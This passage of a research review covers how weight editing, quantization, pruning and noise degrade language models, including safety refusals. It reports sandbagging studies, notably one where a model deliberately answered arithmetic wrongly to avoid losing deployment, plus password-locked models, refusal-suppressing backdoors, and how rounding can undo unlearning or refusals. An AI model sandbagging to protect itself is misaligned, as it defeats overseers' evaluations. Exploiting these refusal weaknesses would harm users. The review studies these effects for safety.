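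Researchers usually edit a model's weights to replace one fact with another. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing; Meng et al., 2022) treats a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The layer receives a key k, a pattern that identifies a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. It multiplies the key by its weights W to produce another pattern, the value, which later layers turn into an answer such as "Paris".

To make the model place the tower in Rome, ROME first picks a layer that strongly affects the answer. It then searches for a value v* that leads the model to say "Rome", and changes the weights so that the tower's key k* produces that value:

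W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Here C = KKᵀ, where K holds keys collected from ordinary text. It plays the same role as H in GPTQ, steering the change away from inputs that the layer often receives. For any other key k, the layer's output shifts by the same vector, v* − Wk*, multiplied by

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

This factor is 1 for the edited subject and ideally close to 0 for everything else. If it is 0.05 for an unrelated subject, one edit moves that subject's output by 5% of the edit's size. A hundred such edits in unrelated directions would move it by about √100 × 5%, or half the size of one edit. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) also links the loss of general abilities after ROME edits to the noise they add to the layer's weights.

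MEMIT, a later method, spreads each change over several layers and can write many facts at once.

### Nearby facts go first

The first losses are usually close to the edited facts. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied up to 1,000 ROME edits, one after another, to GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. At first, new edits succeeded almost every time, but the model increasingly gave the new answers for related subjects too. For example, an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location might also change the model's answer for the Louvre. The model also lost some earlier edits, and its scores on four language tests slipped.

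In sequences of ROME edits, a single edit eventually made the model useless, as early as the 100th edit in some sequences and as late as the 1,000th in others. The same edit ruined the model even when it came first, and such edits changed the layer about 400 times as much as normal ones. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the collapse to ROME's original code. With a corrected version, GPT-J kept its general abilities through 5,000 edits, so the collapse is weak evidence of which abilities are inherently fragile.

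GPT-J collapsed in a similar way after about 1,400 MEMIT edits, and no single edit caused it. GPT2-XL, a smaller model, lost the ability to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing long before it collapsed.

### Which general skills go next?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that editing harms different abilities to roughly the same extent, but their scores suggest that the order in which abilities degrade depends on the model and the editing method. CommonsenseQA, in the table below, tests everyday knowledge with five options per question.

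| Model, editor and number of edits | GSM8K kept | MMLU kept, above chance | CommonsenseQA kept, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, ROME, 20 | 103% | 92% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, ROME, 50 | 29% | 10% | 1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, MEMIT, 100 | 68% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B, ROME, 50 | 42% | 37% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT, 100 | 4% | 0% | 24% |

After 100 MEMIT edits, LLaMA-2's arithmetic had clearly suffered most, with its GSM8K score falling from 14.4% to 9.9%, or about 3.6 standard errors. After 50 ROME edits, arithmetic had suffered least. The model kept more than a quarter of its arithmetic score, but almost none of its above-chance score on knowledge or common sense. The correction for chance is only approximate, because the most heavily edited models often gave no valid answer and scored well below guessing.

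One GSM8K problem shows how the errors changed. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The intact LLaMA-2 correctly added 60, 180 and 126 to get 366. After 50 MEMIT edits, it still worked out 180 and 126 but left out the first month and answered 306. After 100 edits, it answered with only the last month's figure, 126. Its calculations were still right, but they no longer answered the question. After 50 ROME edits, the model multiplied 3 by 3 and answered 9.

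The number of edits, like the number of bits, is a poor measure of how much a model has been degraded. PMET, another editing method, left LLaMA-2 almost unharmed after 1,000 edits, but after 20 edits Mistral-7B scored zero on all four of Li and colleagues' tests. *O-Edit* (2024) reports that ROME and MEMIT still made effective edits after 200 edits and declined rapidly only beyond 500.

An editing method can also look safe because its changes don't last. MEND, which uses a second network to work out each change, left LLaMA-2's scores almost unchanged after 1,000 edits in Li and colleagues' tests. But in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J lost MEND's earlier edits almost at once.

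Li and colleagues also report that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly, but the evidence is mixed. Under ROME, the LLaMA-2 chat model's results nearly match the base model's. After one edit, its GSM8K score falls from 20.3% to 15.3%, exactly the base model's score at that point, so the team may have tested the base model by mistake. Under MEMIT, the chat model held up better than its base model. The instruction-tuned Mistral scored zero on every test after 100 edits, while its base model still scored above zero.

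### Does editing weaken safety?

Li and colleagues' tests can't establish their conclusion that a few dozen edits can compromise safety. They used TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which asks it to classify statements as toxic or not. Neither measures refusal. After 20 ROME edits, the LLaMA-2 chat model's TruthfulQA score had fallen from 30.2% to 29.1%, a drop of about half a standard error. On ToxiGen, where guessing scores 50%, the unedited model scored 51.8%, so it could barely do this task even before editing.

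Many scores on these tests rose again after 100 edits, when several of the editing methods had wrecked the model. Li and colleagues suggest that the damage raised the scores.

### Newer editors

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, attribute the side effects to updates that change the weights too much and overfit the new facts. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the parts of each update that are largest relative to the original weights. It reduced the side effects while retaining more than 94% of editing performance. But RECT did badly on a harder task in *ManiEdit* (2026), where the edits were longer passages of free text. After 100 such edits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored close to zero on three language tests. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. ManiEdit's own method kept scores near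 their original level after 500 edits.

With other recent methods, models keep working through many more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts, and in its examples Llama-3-8B still gives good answers after 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes stored entries for short word sequences and limits how much it changes entries that many texts use. After 5,000 edits, its model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks.

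The largest drop in *EngramEdit* was on MRPC, the same paraphrase test that GPT2-XL failed early under MEMIT. Paraphrase detection may be unusually fragile, but the scoring could also explain the pattern. Both studies used F1, which combines the share of true paraphrases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. A model that starts answering "no" more often can lose most of its F1 score even if it can still distinguish paraphrases from other pairs.

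Collapse seems much harder to repair than to prevent. *EtCon* (2025) adds a training stage after editing to help a model use its edited facts, and this stage largely preserves general skills. But when an editing method called AlphaEdit had already made the model collapse, the extra training could not restore the lost abilities.

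## Does situational awareness survive damage?

Situational awareness combines several abilities, and damage affects them differently. They include a model reporting facts about its own state, such as how many bits its weights use, recognising a dangerous request or a test, and acting on that recognition by refusing or deliberately doing badly. Quantized models can't report that they are quantized, but intact models can't reliably report their precision either. Models can mostly still recognise dangerous requests after their weights are rounded to 4 bits. Adding random noise to the weights can stop a model from deliberately underperforming before it damages the hidden skill, although this effect was much weaker in later experiments than in the first ones.

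### Can a model tell that its weights are quantized?

*Anosognosia in LLMs* is named after a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairments. The researchers quantized four models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B) to 8 and 4 bits with GPTQ, AWQ and round-to-nearest. They asked each copy whether anything inside it had changed, whether its weights were quantized, and whether those weights used 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question had 240 versions, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

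The 8-bit copies answered much like the 16-bit originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B barely changed, and the results varied widely between rounding methods. Some of the 4-bit copies were badly damaged. Round-to-nearest cut Qwen3-32B's MMLU-Pro score from 69.1% to 25.8%, while GPTQ lowered it by only 1.3 points. The researchers think the changes at 4 bits reflect this general loss of ability rather than awareness of it. Showing a model one of its own answers before asking the questions did not consistently improve the results.

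The 16-bit models couldn't reliably say that they were unquantized, so these results don't show that rounding destroys self-knowledge. A dose-response curve for this ability would start at its minimum and couldn't show a decline.

However, the models' activations did contain information about their precision. The researchers gave 3,000 identical questions to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit GPTQ copies of each model and recorded their activations. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that separates labelled cases using a weighted sum of activations, to identify which copy the activations came from. The probe did no better than chance (33%) before the first quantized layer, but was almost 100% accurate just after it. A probe that used the copies' written answers instead stayed below 40% accuracy.

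Rounding isn't random, so it probably shifts the activations in a similar direction whatever the question. A probe can learn that shift from labelled examples of all three copies, but a model has no intact copy of itself for comparison. Comparison also helped models that the researchers trained to judge written answers. They picked out the 4-bit copy's answer more than 85% of the time when they saw answers from all three copies side by side, but hardly beat chance when they saw only one.

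The researchers next trained one small set of extra weights, shared by all three GPTQ copies of a model, to report each copy's precision in bits. The copies saw identical prompts, so the answer could come only from their internal activity. Accuracy passed 90% within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%. In a control with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance.

This skill did not transfer to other kinds of rounding. With the same extra weights attached, 8-bit AWQ and round-to-nearest copies all answered "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers kept GPTQ but changed the size of its weight groups. The models had learned to name a few specific patterns of rounding error, and training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not produce a more general skill.

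### Recognising danger before answering

*Silent Alarm* tests whether rounding disturbs a model's recognition of harmful requests before it writes anything. It uses the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words each layer is making available for later output. For a layer ℓ, the lens measures how a small change in that layer's activations h_ℓ affects the final layer's activations h_L, averaged over many texts:

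J_ℓ = E[∂h_L/∂h_ℓ].

At the last token of the prompt, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by J_ℓ, then applied the model's usual last step for turning activations into word scores. This gave a ranked list of words for each layer. They counted how many of the top 100 were on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality.

They did this for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. If T is a prompt's count summed over all layers, the main score is

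SafetyAUC = P[T(harmful) > T(harmless)],

the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 means that the counts don't separate the two groups. A second score does the same with 47 words that suggest willingness to comply. The table compares 16 bits with 4-bit NF4.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Compliance score | Harmful answers |
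|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 0.503 → 0.506 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 0.838 → 0.850 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

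Rounding to 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, only the smallest model had a large drop. In the three ordinary Qwen3 models, words suggesting compliance became relatively more common on harmful requests. But the share of harmful answers did not rise in any of the six models at 4 bits, so the behavioural results don't support the researchers' claim that increased compliance is the main vulnerability of quantized models.

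The compliance score is also hard to interpret. Gemma scored 0.662 at 16 bits while refusing 96% of the harmful requests, so the word list must include some wording that also appears in polite refusals. The researchers acknowledge that rounding may have changed how the models phrase refusals.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that the same Qwen3-1.7B complied with many more harmful requests at 4 bits, though much of its output was incoherent. *Silent Alarm* used a different 4-bit format, different prompts and a grader that checks for useful harmful content, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

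SafetyAUC may measure more than recognition. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen3-4B lowered the score from 0.973 to 0.593, which the researchers interpret as a loss of the internal distinction between dangerous and safe requests. But the safety list includes refusal words, so a model that no longer prepares to refuse would score lower even if it still recognised the danger. Asking a model directly whether a request is harmful avoids this problem, and by that measure recognition largely survived Orgad and colleagues' targeted pruning.

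Rounding this altered model to 4 bits raised its SafetyAUC to 0.679. The researchers suggest that rounding partly erased the precise edit that had removed the refusal direction. Harmful answers also fell, but only by about 1.2 standard errors, so the drop adds little support.

Recognising danger also doesn't guarantee a refusal. The model with extra safety training separated harmful from harmless requests as well as any other model, yet the grader marked about a third of its answers as harmful. Some of those marks may be mistakes, because the model's typical answer is a statement that the request is illegal, followed by an alternative that the grader could misclassify as harmful help.

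### Noise as a test for sandbagging

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed detecting this by adding random noise to the weights. Noise should lower the score of a model that is doing its best, but it may raise the score of a sandbagging model by disrupting the sandbagging while leaving enough of the skill intact.

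They increased the noise from a standard deviation of 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this with five random draws. Their measure was the improvement ratio,

φ = m/b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score from any noisy copy. Some models had instructions to answer wrongly. Others were *password-locked*, meaning that earlier training had taught them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password.

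| Model and test | φ, doing its best | φ, holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium, ARC | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked, GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The ratio of a model's score after noise to its score before is a poor measure of how much skill survived. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means it scored below 10% before noise, since no score can exceed 100%. Guessing on ARC earns about 25%, so noise that destroyed both the model's skill and its tendency to hold back would still raise its score more than 2.5 times. The GSM8K gains are better evidence that the skill outlasted the tendency to hold back, because GSM8K answers are hard to guess.

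Even models doing their best had ratios above 1, because choosing the best noisy copy also raises the ratio. But the models that were holding back improved much more under the same procedure, so choosing the best copy can't explain the whole effect.

In the most realistic setting, Mistral Large, with about 120 billion weights, was given an incentive to underperform but no instruction to do so. A developer's note said that the model would not be deployed if it did too well in arithmetic. It then solved only 66.6% of 30 GSM8K problems. One wrong answer included reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. Two copies with noise added to their weights solved all 30 problems, and their answers did not mention the incentive to fail.

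This is the closest available evidence that noise can disrupt reasoning about a test. However, Tice and colleagues chose these two copies for their perfect scores, and a copy that ignored the note would probably score well. The noise may have stopped the model from noticing the note, from working out that failure would help it, or only from writing that thought down.

A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, suggests a simpler way for noise to raise a score. It prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B to underperform on 350 GSM8K questions and tested ten random draws of noise at five strengths. Some draws restored the model's normal accuracy. The model had underperformed mostly by guessing an answer without reasoning first, and the noisy copies that did this less often scored higher. The noise may therefore have needed to change only how the reply began, because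 once the model started reasoning step by step, it could solve the problems with its ordinary skill.

### When the noise test fails

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave the method a harder test. At the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, one team trained five models, two of which held back on some tasks, and another team tried to identify those two. The researchers added noise to the weights only after this contest, when they already knew which models were holding back.

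One of the two models, Cedar, was a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless its prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, did the same only on computer-security challenges in which it used tools. On tasks where the models were holding back, noise gave an average improvement ratio of 1.094, compared with 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.018), but it was too small and inconsistent to show whether a particular model was holding back. Cedar's score on some tasks rose by up to a quarter under noise, but it often rose almost as much when Cedar had the password.

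Noise did not stop either model from holding back, even though both still had the skill. Training on a single correct example restored their full performance on the task.

Taylor and colleagues had found ratios of about 2 in models that were only instructed to underperform. Following such an instruction takes an extra step that noise can interrupt. Cedar didn't need to reason about its situation, because training had made the weaker model's answers part of its ordinary behaviour. That can't be the full explanation, though, since Tice and colleagues also found large ratios in password-locked models.

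Fabien Roger also had limited success with a password-locked mathematics model. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025), he added noise to the activations instead of the weights and tested 32 problems. Accuracy didn't improve when the model always chose its most likely token. When it sampled at temperature 1, even the best of 100 noise patterns gave only a small gain. Roger calls the overall results "lukewarm" and thinks the method is weakest for complex behaviours that extend over many tokens.

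He had more success with a simpler form of concealment. Qwen2.5-7B often chose an answer because a square marked it, but usually left out the square when explaining its choice. With noise, it mentioned the square more often. The noise may only have made an unusual explanation more likely, so this doesn't show that it improved the model's knowledge of itself.

A *backdoor* is a trained response to a hidden trigger. Like situationally aware behaviour, it depends on recognising a particular situation and acting on it. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested how pruning affects backdoors that suppress refusals. Removing half the attention heads cut the rate of successful attacks from about 21% to 10%, while the model kept about 75% of its original MMLU score. The researchers conclude that the backdoor degraded faster than general ability.

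The difference nearly disappears after correcting for chance. The backdoor kept about 48% of its effect, and MMLU kept roughly 55% of its margin above guessing. The gap was wider when half the feed-forward layers were removed, where the attack rate fell to about 7% for a similar MMLU score. Some of these losses may reflect worse writing, because a successful attack requires both a working trigger and a usable harmful answer.

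### Does damage affect test awareness itself?

Searches found no study that directly measures test awareness in quantized or pruned models. The sandbagging results don't show whether this awareness survives damage, because a model could stop underperforming while still recognising the test.

Researchers could use linear probes to test whether situational awareness survives damage. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes earlier work that trained such probes to detect test awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The same probe might fail on a copy with rounded weights even if the copy still recognised tests, because rounding shifts activations enough for another probe to identify the copy almost perfectly. Refitting the probe at each level of damage would help distinguish this failure from a loss of test awareness.

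Researchers could also show each damaged copy a mix of real conversations and test prompts, and ask whether each one is a test. They would need to count false alarms as well as correct answers, because a damaged model that calls everything a test would label every test correctly even if it couldn't tell tests from real conversations.

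## Why would some behaviours be more fragile than others?

Several mechanisms could make one behaviour fail before another, and most research on them concerns refusal. Rounding might erase the small weight changes that safety training makes. Refusal might depend on the first few tokens of a reply, on channels that rounding distorts badly, or on too few neurons. Compression methods might also fail to preserve refusals because their calibration text contains none. Experiments support parts of each idea, but none has shown which mechanism causes a compressed model to stop refusing.

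### Can rounding undo late training?

Safety training comes late and usually changes each weight only slightly. If the change is much smaller than a rounding step, most weights will round to the same value as before, so the rounded model might behave as if it had never had the training.

The clearest example is *unlearning*, which is further training to make a model forget particular text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods also trained the model to keep related knowledge. With those four, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after round-to-nearest at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

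The table gives scores for two of these methods on the news articles, before and after 4-bit rounding. Each score, out of 100, measures how closely the model's text matches the correct text.

| Model | Reciting the articles | Questions about them | Questions about articles to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Unlearned, gradient ascent | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 |
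| Unlearned, preference method | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 |
| Never trained on the articles | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |

After rounding, both unlearned models scored nearly the same as the rounded original on all three measures. They also regained knowledge that the unlearning had accidentally damaged. The model that had never seen the articles gained little, so rounding doesn't raise these scores by itself.

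The 83% figure seems to compare each rounded model with the rounded original, which had also lost some of the text. For one method on the Harry Potter novels, Zhang and colleagues report 89%, which matches the rounded model's recitation score of 75.6 divided by the rounded original's 85.3. Dividing by the unrounded original's score of 99.8 would give 76%.

Their explanation is that a change must exceed the rounding step to affect the rounded weight. That is too strict, because a smaller change can push a weight over a boundary if the weight is already close to it. Suppose training raises a weight by δ and the rounding step is Δ. If the weight is equally likely to be anywhere within its step, it crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ. The rounded weight then moves by a full Δ, so the average change is

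(δ/Δ) · Δ = δ,

which is the change that training made. Rounding leaves the update uneven, but on average no smaller.

Whether the uneven update still works depends on how many weights push the output the same way. Suppose an output adds up 4,096 weights, each with an input of 1. If training raised every weight by δ, the output rises by 4,096δ. With a rounding step of 0.01, the typical error is about 0.0029 per weight. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical total error is √4,096, or 64, times the error per weight, about 0.185.

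| δ | Weights that cross a boundary | Rise in output | Ratio to rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 410 | 4.1 | 22 |
| 0.0001 | about 41 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| 0.00001 | about 4 | 0.041 | 0.2 |

An update a tenth the size of the step easily survives, while one a thousandth the size is lost in the rounding error. Eight-bit steps are about 17 times smaller, which raises the lowest ratio from 0.2 to 3.8. This could explain why 8-bit rounding barely affected the unlearned models.

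Zhang and colleagues tested whether update size matters by unlearning with a higher learning rate, which makes larger updates, and training only the most relevant parts of the model. With one method, rounding had raised the score for reciting the Harry Potter novels from 23.8 to 75.6. With the larger updates, the score was 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after. This supports the rounding explanation, although the researchers also changed which parts they trained. With another method, the larger updates did harm, reducing the model's TriviaQA score from 6.7 to zero.

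### Ordinary fine-tuning survives heavy compression

Instruction tuning happens late in training and generally survives rounding, so rounding doesn't usually erase late training. Research on compressing fine-tuning updates also suggests that most updates are more robust than the unlearning results imply.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE ("drop and rescale"), which randomly deletes a share p of the changes that fine-tuning made and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so the average change stays the same. Rounding does something similar. If fine-tuning changes each weight by δ = 0.001 and the rounding step is Δ = 0.01, nine weights in ten lose their change and the tenth moves ten times as far. DARE is gentler in one way, because it adds the surviving changes to a full-precision base model.

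Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually moved weights by no more than 0.002. They could delete 90% of these changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on instruction following, mathematics or programming. They could delete more from larger models. Without rescaling the remaining changes, deleting even 30% or 40% did noticeable harm.

DARE failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, where the weight changes reached about 0.03. When DARE deletes 90% of the changes, it multiplies the rest by ten, so a change of 0.03 becomes 0.3, which could be much larger than the weight itself. Small updates therefore tolerate this kind of damage better than large ones, as long as they are spread across enough weights.

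BitDelta compresses the update even further. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, recorded only whether each weight had gone up or down, plus one shared size for each table of weights:

Δ̂ = α · sign(W_tuned − W_base).

They first set α to the average size of the changes, then adjusted it so that the model's outputs matched those of the fine-tuned model. The table compares this with rounding the whole chat model, which is what most users do.

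| Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 13.6% |
| Chat model | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| Chat update at 1 bit, α unadjusted | 41.1% | 18.3% |
| Chat update at 1 bit, α adjusted | 45.0% | 20.2% |
| Whole chat model at 4 bits (GPTQ) | 44.9% | 19.5% |
| Whole chat model at 2 bits (QuIP#) | 43.7% | 10.8% |

With α adjusted, one bit per weight kept 94% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 73% on GSM8K, but without the adjustment it kept only about a third of the TruthfulQA gain. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) also found that performance fell steeply when α moved away from its proper value. The overall strength of the update seems to matter more than the exact change in any one weight.

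After GPTQ rounded the whole model to 4 bits, the model kept 94% of the TruthfulQA gain. At 2 bits, it kept about three-quarters of that gain, but its arithmetic fell below the base model's level. The arithmetic loss therefore looks more like general damage than an erased update. Neither the DARE nor the BitDelta experiments measured refusals.

Rounding also doesn't easily explain Kadadekar's results, in which 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies lost many refusals but similarly sized Q4_K_M copies lost almost none. If safety training made changes too small to survive 4-bit rounding, all three formats should have lost many refusals. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model to the same refusal rate, some with small weight updates and others with large ones, then round them all to 4 bits and compare how many refusals they lose.

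### A refusal may depend on its first few tokens

A small disturbance could have a large effect on refusals if the opening of a reply determines the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested a base model with no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole reply itself, but to only 16.4% when they started the reply with "I cannot" and 2.1% when they started it with "I apologize, but I cannot".

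A base model has already learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could produce refusals mainly by making their opening words more likely. To check this, Qi and colleagues ran base and safety-trained models on the same harmful answers and compared the models' probabilities for each next token. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to a safety-trained model, its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

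A two-option example shows how a small shift could change the whole reply. Suppose the model gives a refusing opening a score of z_r and a complying one a score of z_c. The probability of the refusing opening is

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_r − z_c)).

If the refusal token scores 5.0 and the answer token scores 4.4, the probability of refusal is 65%. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, that probability falls to 40%, and a model that always picks the most likely token now gives a full answer instead of a full refusal.

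Dependence on one token can't by itself explain why refusals would fail before facts, because naming a capital city also comes down to one or two tokens. Refusals would also need narrower margins. Another possible explanation is that refusals are harder to recover after a bad opening. If a model had a 5% chance of returning to a refusal at each of 20 later points, 64% of replies with a bad opening would still end in refusal, compared with fewer than 10% if the chance were 0.5%.

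Fine-tuning can quickly change how a model begins its replies. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 87.9% after six, and its token probabilities changed most at the start of the reply. But this training pushed the model directly towards complying openings, and there is no particular reason to expect rounding to do the same.

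The evidence from compressed models is weaker. Kadadekar found that changes in a model's uncertainty about its first token did not identify the compressed copies that had lost refusals. A better test would measure the margin between refusing and complying for each prompt before compression, then check whether the prompts with the narrowest margins change first.

Researchers could also compress models whose safety training extends further into the reply, by rounding their weights. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training that made unsafe tokens less likely throughout an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average measure of this suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. If refusals are fragile because they depend mainly on the first few tokens, these models should lose fewer refusals than conventionally trained ones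 after the same rounding. The paper reports that the training helps models resist attackers who write the start of the reply, but this benefit may or may not carry over to damaged weights.

A model may still recognise harm after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through answers, the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn, and examined the activations at those tokens. Harmful answers became easier to distinguish from harmless ones in these activations as the answers went on. Training a model to act on that recognition later in a reply could give it more chances to recover from a bad opening.

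### Does refusal use channels that rounding treats badly?

Rounding several channels with one shared step size causes the largest relative errors in channels with a narrow range. If refusals depend on such channels, the model could stop refusing while most of its output stays the same.

The main evidence comes from rounding activations rather than weights. As a model generates text, it stores a *key* and a *value* for each earlier token in every layer. The keys determine which tokens it attends to, and the values carry information from those tokens. Xu and colleagues rounded this *key-value cache* in eleven instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, leaving the weights at 16 bits. On 1,894 prompts, they measured the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance.

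With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose to only 1.03 times the original. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern at 3 bits, losing only 1.7% of its refusals while its perplexity rose to 31.0. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.

Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but this was probably part of a general collapse. At 6 bits its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original, and its IFEval score had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%.

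Xu and colleagues attribute the selective losses to *outlier channels*, which have much wider ranges than the rest. Suppose one channel spans a range of 60 and a channel used for refusal spans 2. Four bits can represent 16 evenly spaced values, so if both channels share a scale, the gap between values is 60/15 = 4. Everything in the refusal channel then rounds to at most two values. Giving that channel its own scale would shrink the gap to 2/15, or about 0.13, and preserve much more of the signal.

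If R is the widest range and R_c the refusal channel's range, giving each channel its own step cuts the refusal channel's mean squared error by

1 − (R_c/R)².

In this example the reduction is 99.9%. If the refusal channel were itself an outlier with a range of 57, the reduction would be only about 10%. Separate steps should therefore restore refusals in some models but not others.

The researchers tested this by comparing a shared step with separate steps in each model's most sensitive layer. They then tried two repairs across the whole model, one giving each group of 64 channels its own step and the other keeping the first two layers at 16 bits. The table shows the share of refusals lost on AdvBench.

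| Model and cache precision | No repair | Groups of 64 channels | First two layers at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 2.7% | 79.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 88.2% | 1.9% |

Separate steps removed all the refusal losses in Gemma's most sensitive layer, 77% of those in Mistral's and 55% of those in Qwen's. Gemma also gained the most from smaller groups and Qwen the least, as the outlier explanation predicts. The relationship is loose, though, because separate steps removed only 50% of the losses in Yi-1.5-9B's most sensitive layer, yet smaller groups prevented 73% of that model's losses, compared with 52% of Mistral's. Gemma's 100% figure also rests on few cases, since a shared step in that layer changed only 5.4% of its refusals, which matches three out of 56.

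Finer steps reduce errors for every behaviour, so these repairs don't show that refusal is especially exposed. The experiment needs a control skill, such as arithmetic, to check whether the repair restores refusals more than it restores other abilities. Xu and colleagues estimate that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable as the model's representation as a whole, but they reach this figure by assuming that the refusal directions carry far less activity than average.

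A comparison of two models provides more direct evidence. At the most sensitive layer, rounding error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large in the model that gained little from separate steps as in the one that gained a lot. In eight of the nine main models tested, rounding only the keys caused at least 76% of the refusal losses. The damage may therefore come largely from the model attending to the wrong parts of the prompt.

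*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, describes the same eleven-model results, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation. They add that whether a model concentrates refusal in a few places or spreads it out depends on its later training, not its architecture. If so, models with the same architecture but different safety training should fail at different precisions.

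The same mechanism could affect rounded weights, which also share a step size within each group. AWQ protects channels with large activations, which could explain the losses Kadadekar found with AWQ if refusals depend on channels with small activations. However, Kadadekar's measure of rounding error in safety-related neurons did not identify the copies that failed.

### Is the calibration text missing refusals?

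Compression may also neglect refusals because calibration text rarely includes any. The obvious test is to compress the same model with different calibration text.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, tested a related idea. They calibrated on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but changed what the compression method tried to preserve. Before rounding weights and activations to 4 bits, their method adjusts how each layer scales and rotates its numbers. It chooses the adjustments by minimising

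L = KL(p_tuned ‖ p_rounded) − 0.75 · KL(p_base ‖ p_rounded).

KL measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are. The first term pulls the rounded model towards the safety-trained model, using that model's 500 most likely tokens. The second term pushes the rounded model away from the base model, using the 500 tokens whose probabilities changed most during later training.

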